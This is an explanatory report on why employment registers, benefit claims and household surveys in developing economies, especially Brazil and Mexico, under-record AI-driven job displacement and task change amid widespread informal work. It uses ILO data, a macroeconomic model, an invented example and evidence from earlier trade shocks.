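# What formal-sector statistics miss about AI's effects on work in developing economies

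## Informal work and the official statistics that count jobs

Governments count jobs in two main ways. They compile the reports that employers must file when they hire, pay or dismiss someone, and they send interviewers to a sample of households to ask people about their work. The two methods cover much the same workers where nearly every job is registered, but not in most developing economies, where a large share of workers, often the majority, have jobs not covered by tax, labour law and social security. Assessing whether artificial intelligence (AI) is taking or changing jobs in these economies therefore requires first knowing which workers each figure covers.

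Suppose an employer in a Brazilian city buys an AI system to prepare invoices and dismisses its billing clerk. The employer has to report the dismissal, so Brazil's employment register (the government's database of registered jobs) shows one job fewer that month. If the clerk qualifies for unemployment benefit and applies, the number of claims rises by one. If interviewers for the national household survey reach her while she is looking for work, she counts as unemployed. A few weeks later she starts cooking lunches at home and selling them to office workers. No employer reports this work and her business is on no list of firms, so neither the register nor any survey of registered firms changes. Only the household survey can pick up the new work, and it now counts her as employed. The unemployment rate returns to its level before the dismissal, and none of these sources records that AI played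 a part.

### What makes work informal

The British anthropologist Keith Hart coined the term "informal sector" in 1971, in a study of rural migrants working in Ghana. An agreed way to count it came in 1993 from the International Conference of Labour Statisticians (ICLS), where national statisticians meet with representatives of workers and employers to set standards for the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency. The conference's resolution defined the sector by type of enterprise. Broadly, an enterprise was informal if it was not a legal entity separate from its owners, sold at least some of what it produced, and either was unregistered, had unregistered staff or fell below a size set by each country. In 2003 the conference added guidelines defining informal jobs, which a person could hold in any kind of enterprise.

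*Informal Work and How to Measure It* (2024), a paper from the Global Labour University, a network of unions and universities, attributes the revision of the two standards to terms that overlapped without clear boundaries. Countries also applied different criteria, which the old standards allowed. The ILO's *Indicator 8.3.1* (2023), the technical notes to the UN's indicator of informality, acknowledges that these differences greatly hinder comparison between countries. Michael Frosch of the ILO also attributes the revision to changes in the general standards for labour statistics and to the experience countries had gained in measuring informality. The conference adopted the new resolution unanimously in October 2023.

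Under that resolution, the **informal sector** consists of economic units that produce goods and services mainly for the market, to earn income and profit, and that the authorities do not formally recognise as market producers. According to WIEGO, a research and advocacy network for informal workers, such a unit typically has no entry in a national registration system, no legal existence apart from its owner, and no complete set of accounts for tax. One person selling lunches from a kitchen counts as a unit.

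**Informal employment** is a property of the job. The resolution defines it as any work for pay or profit that formal arrangements do not cover "in law or in practice". These arrangements are commercial law, the duty to report economic activity, income tax, labour law and the social security rules that protect people against the risks of their work. The words "in practice" matter because many workers have legal rights that their employers ignore.

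A formal-sector business can employ people informally, as when a registered supermarket pays a shelf stacker in cash and keeps her off the payroll. The 1993 resolution classified enterprises, so it would not have counted her job as informal. People Matters' *Nearly 58% of global workforce still trapped in informal employment*, a trade-press account of a recent ILO analysis, reports that informal jobs in the formal sector make up a substantial part of all informal employment in Nauru and Brunei Darussalam, and that more than half of public-sector employment in Timor-Leste and Cambodia is informal.

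The second case is a self-employed driver who has registered his one-person business and pays his contributions. If he finds his own customers and sets his own prices, he is an independent worker, and his job is formal because his business is. If he gets his rides through an app that controls access to passengers, he is more likely a "dependent contractor", a category the conference created in 2018 for people who work for profit but lack real control over the work or direct access to the market. His job can still be formal if he has formal status himself and the protections reach him in practice, but according to People Matters, informality among dependent contractors is close to 100 per cent in many countries. The category is politically sensitive. In 2023, employer delegates moved to strike every mention of digital platform work from the resolution, but withdrew the motion when nobody supported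 it.

A young woman who works unpaid on her parents' farm is the hardest of the three to classify. If the farm mainly sells its crops, she is a contributing family worker and counts as employed, almost certainly informally, since few countries extend formal arrangements to such work. If the farm mainly feeds the household, she is not employed under a standard that the conference adopted in 2013, which narrowed employment to work for pay or profit. Statisticians instead measure her work separately, as production for own use. She can therefore move in or out of the employment figures without any change in her work when a statistical office updates its definitions, which some offices have not yet done.

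### How much of the world's work is informal

In 2025, 57.9 per cent of the world's workers were in informal employment, slightly more than the 57.4 per cent in 2015, according to the latest ILO estimates in the UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026*.

| Region | Informal employment, 2025 (% of all employment) |
|---|---|
| World | 57.9 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 87.6 |
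| Southern Asia | 85.6 |
| Oceania without Australia and New Zealand | 77.2 |
| Northern Africa | 62.7 |
| Eastern and South-eastern Asia | 53.9 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 51.2 |
| Central Asia | 40.4 |
| Western Asia | 38.5 |
| Northern America and Europe | 8.1 |
| Australia and New Zealand | 1.4 |

The share is 88.6 per cent in the countries that the UN classes as least developed, a group that cuts across these regions. Worldwide, the number is about 2.1 billion people in 2026, as Lennon (2026) reports in *Global employment stable but decent jobs in short supply*, a UN News article on the ILO's annual outlook. The article places all of them "in the informal sector", a common confusion. The figure actually measures informal employment, which includes the shelf-stacker in the registered supermarket. If 186 million unemployed people are 4.9 per cent of the labour force, some 3.6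 billion people have work, and 57.9 per cent of 3.6 billion is 2.1 billion.

Some occupations are informal nearly everywhere. The ILO estimates that 66.5 million domestic workers, more than four in five, worked informally in 2025 (Global Issues, *Four in five domestic workers lack formal job protections, UN finds*, 2026).

These regional rates show the size of the problem well enough, but they are poorly suited to tracking the effects of a new technology. According to the ILO's 2023 notes, the global series still uses the 1982 definition of employment, so it includes subsistence farmers whom the newer standard excludes. A quarter of the countries in the target sample had no informality data for any year. The ILO estimates missing observations with statistical models that use variables such as income per head and urbanisation. These estimates cannot reflect clerks losing their jobs to software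 unless the loss first shows up in national income. Our World in Data's *Share of workers in informal employment* (2026), which republishes the country series, also warns that data under the older and newer definitions are not fully comparable.

### What employers report, and what households report

Employment registers are built from reports that employers are legally required to file. Brazil has two, which are among the most detailed in any developing economy. RAIS, which dates from a 1975 decree, is annual, while Novo Caged tracks hires and separations each month. Employers used to file a separate declaration for RAIS, but the labour ministry now derives it from the payroll and contract information they submit through a single digital system, eSocial. Because a register is meant to cover every registered job, it has no sampling error, and analysts can break the data down finely. The ministry's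 monthly release, for example, splits job gains and losses by characteristics including industry, state, age, schooling and pay. This gives registers a great advantage over surveys for studying groups such as young office staff in one industry.

Registers also have errors. Employers file late, so first figures change. Brazil's net gain for January 2025 rose from 137,303 jobs in the first count to 154,396 after late reports were added, according to the Ministério do Trabalho e Emprego's *Estatísticas Mensais do Emprego Formal* (2026).

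The larger limit is that not everyone in formal work has to report. The Ministério do Trabalho e Emprego's *Relação Anual de Informações Sociais*, the presentation of the annual register for 2025, lists those who must report as companies, public bodies, and farmers and professionals who employ staff. It exempts people without employees who are registered under MEI, Brazil's simplified scheme for one-person businesses. The self-employed driver may well be one of them. He has a tax number, pays social security contributions and does formal work by the international definition, but he does not appear in the employment register. A worker's absence from a register is therefore weaker evidence of informality than it seems.

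To survey registered firms, a statistical office draws a sample from a business list and asks each firm how many people it employs and what it pays them. The food seller is not on the list. The shelf-stacker's employer is, but an employer who hides her from the tax office has little reason to report her to the statistical office.

Unemployment benefit claims cover even less. They leave out people who lose informal jobs, and they count people who lose registered jobs only if they qualify for benefit and apply. In Brazil, workers must apply between 7 and 120 days after leaving the job. In January 2026, employers there reported 2.10 million separations and workers filed 652,660 claims. The claims do not correspond exactly to that month's separations because of the application window, and people who resign do not normally qualify, but the comparison gives an idea of how many departures from registered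 jobs the claims miss.

The labour force survey is the only one of these official sources that covers both formal and informal work. Interviewers ask a random sample of households who worked in a given week, in what occupation, for how many hours and for how much. They also ask about contracts, contributions or registration, and the statistical office uses the answers to classify each job as formal or informal. The ILO prefers such surveys as a source on informality, provided they include enough questions to make that distinction. Interviewers for Brazil's survey, the PNAD Contínua, return to many of the same homes, and 80 per cent of the dwellings in one quarter's sample were also in the previous quarter's. The survey could therefore, in principle, record the clerk both while she has a signed work card and later, when she is selling lunches.

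Surveys also miss some informal work. The ILO's indicator classifies people by their main job only, so an accountant who loses an informal evening job is still counted as a formal worker. Some groups are hard to reach by sampling households. WIEGO gives waste pickers as an example and describes projects in which citizens help collect the missing data. Every survey estimate also has a margin of error, which is wide for small groups of workers.

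### Brazil in numbers

Brazil is a useful test because both kinds of source are good there. The household figures come from the *Pesquisa Nacional por Amostra de Domicílios Contínua* (2026), published by IBGE, the national statistics office. They show 103.1 million people in work in April to June 2026, 1.08 million more than in the first quarter.

| Source | What it counts | Date | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
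| Novo Caged | Registered jobs, without statutory public servants | January 2026 | 48.6 million |
| RAIS | Registered jobs, with 12.7 million statutory public servants | 31 December 2025 | 60.0 million |
| PNAD Contínua | People aged 14 and over in work, registered or not | January–March 2026 | about 102.0 million |

On these figures, the monthly register (Novo Caged) has 48 jobs for every 100 people in work, and the annual one (RAIS) has 59. Most of the difference comes from statutory public servants, who are employed under public-service law instead of the labour code. Even without them, the two registers differ by more than 2 per cent, although the same ministry keeps both. RAIS shows 47.3 million jobs at the end of December, while Novo Caged shows 48.5 million for the same month.

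Dividing jobs in the registers by people in the survey also overstates the registers' coverage, because someone with two contracts appears twice in the registers and once in the survey. The registers also include "intermittent" contracts, under which an employer calls the worker in when needed. In 2024, two thirds of these involved no hours worked. In the survey, 39.4 million people had a private-sector job with a signed work card as of mid-2026, about 9 million fewer than the number of jobs in the monthly register. Double contracts and idle ones would explain part of that gap. Public employees under the ordinary labour code would explain another part, because the monthly register includes them and the survey puts them in another category.

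The registers leave out a mixed group of people. The survey found 26.1 million own-account workers, from street vendors to registered consultants, and 13.6 million private employees without a signed card. It also found 5.4 million domestic workers, compared with 1,286 jobs in domestic services in Novo Caged. That gap reflects the register's coverage more than informality, because private households do not appear among the employers who must report. Even a housekeeper with a signed card and full contributions can be missing.

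A researcher who looks for AI's effects only in Brazil's registers studies roughly half the workforce. These workers have written contracts, and they are more likely than other workers to have office jobs and larger employers. In Brazil's region, about half of employment is informal. In a country with sub-Saharan Africa's average rate of informality, an equally well-run register would cover perhaps one worker in eight.

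### Why the unemployment rate can stay low

A person counts as unemployed only if they did no work in the survey's reference week, have looked for work recently (in Brazil, within the past 30 days) and are available to start. Under international standards, one hour of work for pay or profit in that week is enough to count as employed, so a clerk who loses her job and then spends an hour that week selling lunches is counted as employed.

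This definition works reasonably well where benefits or savings let people search for a few months. In countries without them, people who lose a job take whatever work they can find, often within days, and much of it is informal. The ILO writes that in such places the unemployment rate alone gives "a very incomplete picture". The UN Statistics Division's *Decent work and economic growth* reports a historically low global unemployment rate of 4.9 per cent in 2025, but an informality rate that has hardly changed in ten years. According to Lennon's summary, unemployment was lower in Asia and the Pacific, where informal work is widespread, than in Europe and Central Asia (4.1 per cent compared with 5.5 per cent).

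In poor countries, a flat unemployment rate is very little evidence of whether AI has displaced anyone, though the rate still has some use. It was higher in 2025 than in 2015 in the least developed countries and in sub-Saharan Africa. Young people with some education and parents who can support them do wait for suitable jobs, and they are also the people most likely to have applied for the clerical posts that AI might remove.

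Statisticians can partly remedy this by also counting the underemployed, who have work but want more hours and are available for them. In the second quarter of 2026, Brazil had 5.9 million unemployed people and 4.1 million underemployed. Another 4.7 million were outside the labour force but close to it, for instance because they wanted a job but had given up looking. Together, the three groups made up 12.9 per cent of an enlarged labour force, according to IBGE, Brazil's statistics agency. That is well over twice the unemployment rate of 5.4 per cent. Underemployment and informality also tend to go together. According to an ILO analysis described by People Matters, more than 90 per cent of underemployed workers in Cambodia, Laos, Malawi and Nigeria have informal jobs.

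Even this wider measure can miss the clerk. Suppose she cooks and sells food for fifty hours a week and earns half her old wage. She counts as employed, and because she does not want more hours, she does not count as underemployed. But she has lost income, sick pay and pension contributions. A survey can show that loss only if it includes questions about earnings and job status, and someone compares her answers from before and after she changed work.

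### Losing a job and doing it differently

The clerk's case is an example of displacement, the loss of a job because AI does the work. Displacement also includes hires that never happen. If new software leads an employer to hire no junior clerks instead of two, the employer has no dismissals or hires to report. A register can show this only as fewer hires than would otherwise be expected. Brazilian employers reported 2.2 million hires in January 2026 alone, so a modest shortfall in one occupation is easy to overlook in the total. The people who did not get the jobs may also never have been in the register.

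Official statistics are worse at recording changes in the tasks within a job. Suppose the employer had kept the clerk and asked her to check the invoices that the AI system drafts and deal with customers who dispute them. Her work would be quite different, but the register would show the same contract, probably with the same occupation code and pay. A labour force survey would show the same occupation and roughly the same hours, since it normally records people's jobs but not the tasks they involve. Researchers often use exposure scores here, which estimate how much of an occupation's work AI could do. These scores measure only potential, so hers would be the same whether or not her employer had bought the software.

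Informal workers' tasks can change too. The food seller might use a chatbot on her phone to work out prices, write her menu and answer customers' messages, and might serve more people as a result. If the household survey reached her, it would still record her as an own-account worker in food preparation.

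## Where displaced workers go in theory, and which figures would move

*Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (Montes-Rojas, Toledo and Rodriguez Repeti, 2026) simulates a fall in the price of AI in a typical Latin American economy, where about half of all work is informal. In its main simulations, informal work grows whether or not AI displaces anyone, and formal work can grow even when AI is a fairly good replacement for workers. These results complicate the seemingly natural expectation that registered employment falls and informal employment rises when AI takes registered jobs.

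### A model with two labour markets

The paper is based on a dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model, a type that many central banks use. In the model, households and firms make the best choices they can over time, and prices adjust until supply equals demand in every market.

Formal firms use three inputs: capital such as machinery, formal labour, and AI from abroad, which they pay for afresh each quarter, much like a subscription. AI and labour form a bundle, Z, which firms combine with capital, K, to produce output, Y:

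Y = A × K^0.4 × Z^0.6

Z = [θM^ρ + (1 − θ)F^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here A is productivity, M is the quantity of AI, F is hours of formal labour, and θ is the weight of AI in the bundle, set at 0.1. The important number is σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms switch between AI and workers when one becomes cheaper relative to the other. If W is the wage and p the price of AI, the most profitable mix is:

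M/F = [θ/(1 − θ) × W/p]^σ

Suppose AI becomes 1 per cent cheaper, wages stay the same, and a firm has a fixed budget for AI and labour. If σ is 1.5, the firm uses about 1.5 per cent more AI per hour of labour, so it spends about 0.5 per cent more on AI for each hour. It then has to cut labour, which makes AI a substitute for workers. If σ is 0.8, the firm uses only 0.8 per cent more AI per hour of labour, so it spends 0.2 per cent less on AI for each hour. It can then afford more labour, which makes AI a complement to workers.

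Informal producers use labour alone and sell only within the country. Their output is B × N^0.65, where B is their productivity and N their hours of work. Because the exponent is below one, each extra hour adds less than the hour before. Workers move freely between the two sectors, so an hour has to pay the same in both:

W = q × 0.65 × B × N^(−0.35)

The right-hand side is the value of what the last hour of informal work produces, where q is the price of informal goods. If formal wages fell and q stayed the same, people would move into informal work until the value of an hour there fell to the new formal wage. But q rises when households have more money, because they want more informal goods.

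### Cheaper AI in the simulations

Cheaper AI lowers firms' costs, and because real firms' budgets are not fixed, they produce more and need more of the other inputs. In the standard version of the model, the country also pays off some foreign debt, which lowers interest rates and encourages investment, and the additional capital makes formal workers more productive. Formal employment therefore falls only if σ is above about 1.35, compared with a threshold of 1 if budgets were fixed.

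The threshold also depends on how easily customers switch between formal and informal goods. If they switch easily, it rises to about 1.88. If they want the two in nearly fixed proportions, formal employment drops at first even when AI complements labour. In that case, higher formal output raises demand for informal goods, which take a lot of labour to produce, and the competition for workers pushes up the wages formal firms have to pay.

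There are no direct estimates of σ for AI in Latin America. Montes-Rojas and colleagues consider values from 0.8 to 1.6 plausible on indirect evidence, and 1.35 lies inside that range. Their model therefore does not settle even whether registered employment would go up or down. They simulate a 1 per cent fall in the price of AI with one value on either side of the threshold:

| Sum of quarterly deviations from normal over five years | AI substitutes for labour (σ = 1.5) | AI complements labour (σ = 0.8) |
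|---|---|---|
| Formal employment | −0.01% | +0.09% |
| Informal employment | +0.05% to +0.06% | +0.11% to +0.13% |
| Real wage | +0.45% | about +1.66% |

These effects are tiny. The paper reports them multiplied by 1,000, and the percentages here treat them as proportional deviations. Each is a sum over twenty quarters, so in a country with 5 million formal workers, −0.01 per cent would mean about 25 fewer jobs on average over the five years. The shock is also small and temporary, with half of the price fall reversed after about seven quarters. A large and lasting fall would have larger effects, but these simulations do not measure them.

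The direction of the changes is more useful than their size, especially for informal work. When AI substitutes for labour, formal employment falls by 0.01 per cent and informal employment rises by five or six times as much. The two sectors start out the same size, so people leaving formal jobs can account for at most about a fifth of the informal growth. The rest comes from people working more hours, because cheaper AI makes households richer, they buy more informal goods, and pay rises. When AI complements labour, informal work grows even faster, although formal firms are hiring. Rising informal employment in this economy is therefore weak evidence of displacement, which causes only a small part of the rise in the first case and none of it in the second.

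Displacement can also happen without any growth in informal work. Firms may adopt more AI for reasons other than its price, for instance because managers favour automation, which the model represents as a rise in θ. Formal employment then falls, and informal employment falls too because households earn less and buy fewer informal goods. Total hours of work and wages also fall. These declines occur at both values of σ, but they are smaller when AI complements labour.

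### Equal wages, no unemployment and one household

The model assumes that workers move freely between the sectors, so the last hour of work pays the same in both and nobody loses earnings by going informal. It therefore cannot represent the billing clerk who sells lunches for half her old wage. Evidence from India suggests otherwise. *Informality, Education-Occupation Mismatch, and Wages* (2023) finds that informally employed workers earn less than formally employed ones, whether they work in the formal or the informal sector. The two groups may differ in other ways, so the comparison does not show how much a particular worker would lose by moving. But the lower pay is associated mainly with the type of job, while the model divides workers by the type of producer, so it also leaves out the supermarket's off-the-books shelf stacker.

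The model also has no unemployment. It counts hours of work and assumes that anyone who wants to work at the going wage can do so at once. *Labor Market Reforms, Flexibility, and Employment Transitions Across Formal and Informal Sectors* (2025) uses a different kind of model, in which unemployed people take time to find jobs and firms take time to fill vacancies. The number of matches rises with both unemployment and vacancies, but less than proportionally if only one of them increases. Formal firms must pay severance when they dismiss workers on long-term contracts, while informal firms can dismiss freely but are less productive. In an economy like this, a displaced clerk may spend months looking for work, and the unemployment rate would rise in the meantime.

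A third simplification, which matters most for who loses, is that a single household supplies all the labour, formal and informal, and receives all the profits and capital income. If clerks lose wages to cheaper AI and their employers' profits rise, the model shows only the net effect on that household. This effect is a gain equivalent to 0.04 per cent more consumption when AI substitutes for labour and 0.52 per cent more when AI complements it. Montes-Rojas and colleagues warn that these figures cannot show which workers gain or lose.

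The paper breaks the gain down by source of income, but the breakdown is hard to reconcile with the rest of its results, so it is safer not to draw conclusions from it. Under complementarity, informal labour income makes a negative contribution of 0.38 per cent, although informal hours and the wage both rise in the simulation. Under substitution, formal labour income also makes a negative contribution, although the wage rises far more than formal hours fall.

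A model with several kinds of household could do better. Montes-Rojas and colleagues propose one in which formal households can save and borrow while informal households spend what they earn. Economists at Colombia's central bank have already built a similar model, though not to study AI. In *Labor Informality and Macroeconomic Volatility*, by Ávila-Montealegre, Ospina-Tejeiro and colleagues, formal and informal workers face separate labour markets, differ in productivity and have wages that adjust slowly. When wages are slow to fall, employers who need less labour have more reason to cut jobs, and a register can record those cuts.

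### An invented country of 10 million workers

This example uses invented round numbers to show the effect on official figures. A country has 10 million people in work, 4 million of them in its employment register, and another 500,000 unemployed. For simplicity, every worker outside the register is informal and nobody has two jobs. Over a year, AI displaces 100,000 registered clerks. By year-end, 60,000 of them work informally, 15,000 are unemployed and 25,000 have stopped looking for work. Nothing else changes, except in the last column, where 100,000 market traders also join the register.

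| | Before | Clerks displaced | Clerks displaced, traders register |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the register | 4,000,000 | 3,900,000 | 4,000,000 |
| In informal work | 6,000,000 | 6,060,000 | 5,960,000 |
| All people in work | 10,000,000 | 9,960,000 | 9,960,000 |
| Unemployed | 500,000 | 515,000 | 515,000 |
| Unemployment rate | 4.76% | 4.92% | 4.92% |
| Informal share of employment | 60.0% | 60.8% | 59.8% |

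With displacement alone, the register falls by 2.5 per cent. Total employment falls by 0.4 per cent, because most of the clerks are working again, and the unemployment rate rises by about 0.15 percentage points. The change is clearest in the register, but the register overstates the loss of work because it no longer includes any of the 100,000 clerks, even those who have found other work.

The rise in unemployment is small largely because 25,000 people gave up looking. Had they continued, the rate would have risen by 0.38 points. Timing also matters. If clerks lost their jobs at a steady pace, all looked for work, and each found some after about eight weeks, only about 15,000 would be unemployed at any given time, although all 100,000 would have been unemployed at some point. Annual registers can miss short spells without work in a similar way. Brazil's RAIS counts the jobs that exist on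 31 December, so a clerk who loses one registered job in February and has another by December makes no difference to the total.

The most important guess in the example is how displaced workers split between informal work, unemployment and giving up looking for a job. Earlier trade and robot shocks give some evidence of what the real split might be.

### New registrations that hide lost jobs

In the last column of the table, the register counts as many workers at the end of the year as at the start. The newly registered traders offset the clerks who lost their jobs, but the traders were already working, so registering them creates no jobs. The informal share falls slightly, and a government could present the year as one of modest progress. Only the survey's figures for total employment and unemployment still show that jobs were lost.

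This happened on a much larger scale in Mexico, though for reasons unrelated to AI. On 1 July 2025 the country began a trial of compulsory social security for people who drive or deliver through apps. The register of the Mexican Social Security Institute (IMSS) grew by 1,266,025 jobs that month, the largest monthly increase ever, according to its *Puestos de trabajo afiliados al Instituto Mexicano del Seguro Social* (2025). Cervantes Arenillas (2025), of the bank BBVA's research department, pointed out in *Empleo formal en retroceso pese a máximos históricos* that these were existing jobs. Without the 1.29 million platform workers, the register would have shrunk by about 25,300.

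The breakdown of the total showed that the increase was unusual. CEFP, a research centre of Mexico's Congress, noted that permanent posts fell by 0.09 per cent in July while the rest grew by half. Registered jobs in transport and communications were 71 per cent higher than a year earlier, but Cervantes Arenillas estimates that the rise would have been 1.6 per cent without the platform workers. The newly registered workers' low reported earnings also pulled down average pay, so annual real wage growth was 0.8 per cent instead of about 3.2 per cent. A researcher looking for AI's effect on pay could have mistaken this effect for a slowdown in wages.

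The distortion then reversed. El Cronista's *Empleo formal en México tiene su peor año desde la pandemia* reports that the 2025 total included only 206,521 platform posts, down from 1.29 million in July. On these figures, the whole register shrank by more than a million posts in five months, and the drop in platform posts accounts for nearly all of the decline. Over the full year, the register grew by about 279,000 posts, a gain about 30 per cent larger than in 2024. Without the platform posts, it grew by 72,176, the weakest growth since 2020.

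Mexico's figures remained usable because the social security institute (IMSS) could identify the new group, platform workers. It later began to report jobs separately from a wider count that includes them. In October 2026 the wider count was 23.09 million, and the two still differed by about 229,000 (Piz, 2026, *Nos faltan 10 millones de empleos formales*). Market traders who register one by one, in many trades, would be much harder to separate out.

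It also matters whom a register counts. Brazil's registers leave out self-employed traders without staff, even those who have registered their businesses. If 100,000 clerks lost their jobs and 100,000 such traders registered, the total would still show the loss. It could stay hidden if employers instead added 100,000 existing informal employees to the payroll.

### Crowding

The 60,000 clerks who take up informal work in the invented country add 1 per cent to the informal workforce, which also affects the people already in it. If prices stay the same, output per informal worker falls by about 0.35 per cent, given the model's exponent of 0.65. If customers instead spend a fixed total on informal goods, earnings per worker fall by about 1 per cent.

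An average over 6 million people hides most of the problem, because former clerks will not spread evenly across farming, building and street trading. Suppose all 60,000 start selling cooked food in cities where 300,000 people already do so, each earning 1,000 pesos a month. If customers spend no more than before and the sellers share the trade equally, each seller now earns 833 pesos. The original sellers have lost a sixth of their income because of a technology they may never have used. They still work in the same occupation, perhaps for the same hours, so their loss does not change any count of jobs. They also cannot claim unemployment benefit, because they have not lost a job.

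Informal workers' actual losses could be larger or smaller. They grow when office workers who lose their jobs stop buying lunch near the office. But if cheaper AI raises incomes elsewhere, as in the simulations where AI's price falls, some customers will buy more, and informal earnings could rise even with displaced workers joining the sector. Employment figures cannot distinguish between these outcomes, but a survey of informal workers' earnings by occupation and area could.

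### Hires that never happen

In the example, employers dismissed the clerks, but they could also cut the same number of posts by not replacing people who resign or retire. The register would again fall by 100,000, but dismissals and benefit claims would not rise.

In a growing economy, job losses from AI may not show up as a fall in registered employment. If the country would have added 100,000 registered jobs without AI and adds none with it, the register stays at 4 million and every row of the table can look the same at the end of the year as at the start. The loss is visible only in comparison with what would have happened without AI. The headline figure of Brazil's monthly register, Novo Caged, can hide such a loss because it is hires minus separations. The balance for 2025 was a gain of 1.27 million jobs, according to Ministério do Trabalho e Emprego's *MTE em Movimento*. If AI prevented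 100,000 hires that year, the balance would have been 1.37 million without it, and either figure would have looked like good news.

To find the missing hires, researchers have to estimate what hiring would have been without AI. They usually do this by comparing occupations or firms that AI affects more with those it affects less. Registers suit this well, but they cannot show what happened to the people who were never hired.

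### Employees who become contractors

A register can also show a loss of jobs when nobody has stopped working. Suppose employers in the invented country end the contracts of 100,000 clerks and hire them back the next day as independent businesses doing the same work. The register falls by 2.5 per cent, as it did when AI displaced them, but total employment and unemployment do not change.

Brazilians call this practice "pejotização", after the abbreviation for a legal entity. About 5.5 million registered employees became contractors between January 2022 and July 2025, according to slides published by the Câmara dos Deputados, the lower house of Congress, which cite a technical note by the labour inspectorate. That is about 128,000 a month, more than the annual displacement in the invented country, whose register is about a twelfth the size of Brazil's monthly one. The slides are campaign material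 against the practice, which they describe as fraud, and the figure alone does not show how many people went on working for the same employer. Still, the figure shows that a fall in registered clerical jobs could have a cause other than AI. The period also began before generative AI was in wide use.

Hiring a contractor is legal in Brazil, but the law does not clearly separate contractors from employees, and a court can rule that a contractor is really an employee. The Supreme Court agreed in April 2025 to set a general rule but had not done so by September 2026 (Miranda, 2026, *Contratar PJ é ilegal?*). Lower courts resumed hearing such cases in June and decide each one on its facts, including whether the worker takes orders, has to do the work in person and does it regularly for pay.

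Many contractors use MEI, the simplified scheme for one-person businesses. Brazil created it in 2008 to bring informal traders, estimated earlier at just over 9 million, into the formal economy. In *Empreendedor Individual*, a paper from the government research institute IPEA, Oliveira asks whether the scheme extends formal status to more people or replaces employment. A new MEI registration can mean either, since it may come from a street trader who has gained a pension or a clerk who has lost paid holidays. If the clerk instead sets up an ordinary company without staff, the company has to file a "negative" RAIS declaration, and RAIS then records her as a business with no employees rather than as a registered employee.

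Household surveys help distinguish reclassification from displacement. If they show fewer registered clerks but more self-employed ones, reclassification is a likely explanation. If they show more self-employed food sellers instead, displacement is more plausible.

Statisticians can follow the same person by linking records. For its *Statistics of the Register of Individual Micro Entrepreneurs*, IBGE combined tax and business records with RAIS. It found that of the roughly 14.5 million people registered under MEI in 2022, 10.5 million had previously been registered employees, according to the news outlet Brasil de Fato. Of those former employees, 60.7 per cent had been dismissed and 24.8 per cent had resigned. The categories also overlap, since 17.3 per cent of all those in the scheme in 2022 also had a job as an employee.

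When linked records show a clerk's dismissal followed by a new one-person business, her employer may have reclassified her as a contractor, or she may have lost her job and registered a lunch business. Researchers would need to know who pays her invoices to tell which happened. If she sells lunches without registering, the records end with her dismissal.

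## What earlier trade, robot and pandemic shocks showed

In the invented country of 10 million workers, 60 of every 100 displaced clerks had moved into informal work by the end of the year, but that share was a guess. Real shocks suggest that it depends heavily on the kind of shock and on how long afterward one counts. After Brazil opened its economy to imports in the 1990s, informal work absorbed people who had lost formal jobs, but mostly more than five years after the last tariff cuts. In Mexico in April 2020, informal work itself collapsed, and the employment register showed only a small part of the loss.

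### Brazil's tariff cuts in the register

Between 1990 and 1995, Brazil cut its average import tariff from 30.5 to 12.8 per cent. Tariffs on clothing and rubber fell by more than 30 percentage points, while those on farm products hardly changed, so a town that made clothes faced far more new competition than a farming town. Dix-Carneiro and Kovak (2017), in *Margins of Labor Market Adjustment to Trade*, used these differences to estimate what the cuts did to workers. They calculated a shock for each local labour market:

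Regional shock = sum over industries of (industry's weight in the region) × (fall in ln(1 + tariff))

An industry's weight depends mainly on how many of the region's workers it employs. The fall in ln(1 + tariff) is roughly the percentage by which the tariff cut lowered the price of competing imports. If half of a region's weight is in an industry where import prices fell by 20 per cent, and half is in farming, where they did not fall, the region's shock is 10 points. A region near the top of the national ranking had a shock of 10.7 points and one near the bottom had a shock of 0.2 points, so the results below are all for a 10-point difference.

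The government cut the highest tariffs most, and the pattern of those tariffs dated from 1957, so officials probably did not base the cuts on how each industry was doing in 1990. Cuts chosen that way would have made the comparison misleading.

RAIS, Brazil's annual register of formal jobs, lets researchers follow a worker from one formal job to the next. Dix-Carneiro and Kovak used it to track 585,078 people who were aged 25 to 44 at the end of 1989 and had formal jobs in farming, mining or manufacturing. They compared similar workers in the same state whose home regions were hit more or less hard by tariff cuts. Over the next 21 years, workers from the harder-hit regions spent 9.9 fewer months in formal jobs, compared with an average of 125 months for the whole group. They also lost formal earnings worth 1.8 years of their earlier pay. The gap was still widening in 2010, fifteen years after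 the last cuts, and these workers were no more likely than others to take a formal job in another region.

A researcher using only the register would conclude that the damage kept growing and that workers never recovered, but she could not tell what they were doing instead. She would also probably overestimate their lost earnings, because the register excludes informal earnings.

### What the census added

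To find out where people went, Dix-Carneiro and Kovak used the population censuses of 1991, 2000 and 2010. Census interviewers asked about all kinds of work and whether employees had a signed work card. By 2000, the share of working-age people without any work had risen by 3.0 percentage points more in the harder-hit regions than elsewhere. The share in informal work had also risen more there, but the difference was somewhat smaller. By 2010, the difference in the share without work had almost disappeared, while the share in informal work had risen by 5.3 points more in the harder-hit regions.

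Every working-age person is in formal work, in informal work or not employed, so these changes give a rough estimate of the split between informal work and non-employment that was assumed for the invented country. Five years after the last cuts, less than half of the shift out of formal work had gone into informal work. After another ten years, nearly all of it had. The register showed steady deterioration throughout and did not capture this move from non-employment to informal work.

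The censuses do not follow individuals, so they cannot prove that the people without work in 2000 had moved into informal jobs by 2010. Dix-Carneiro and Kovak found the same pattern when they followed people born in the same years from one census to the next, which rules out new generations of workers as the explanation. They also cite evidence that unemployed Brazilians moved into informal jobs four to five times as often as into formal ones.

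A second limitation is that they counted everyone without a signed card as informal, including all the self-employed. Self-employment accounts for the rise up to 2010, but some self-employed people may have registered their businesses and paid contributions, which could make them formal under the international definition.

The slow timing helps explain why earlier studies of the same tariff cuts found little effect on informality. Naercio Menezes-Filho and Marc-Andreas Muendler used a household survey to follow factory workers from one year to the next. They found that tariff cuts pushed more of them out of work, but did not find a significant increase in moves to informal jobs. If many displaced workers first spent more than a year without work, as Dix-Carneiro and Kovak suggest, the survey would have missed their later moves into informal jobs. Pinelopi Goldberg and Nina Pavcnik compared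 manufacturing industries and also found no effect, but their method could not detect people who left manufacturing.

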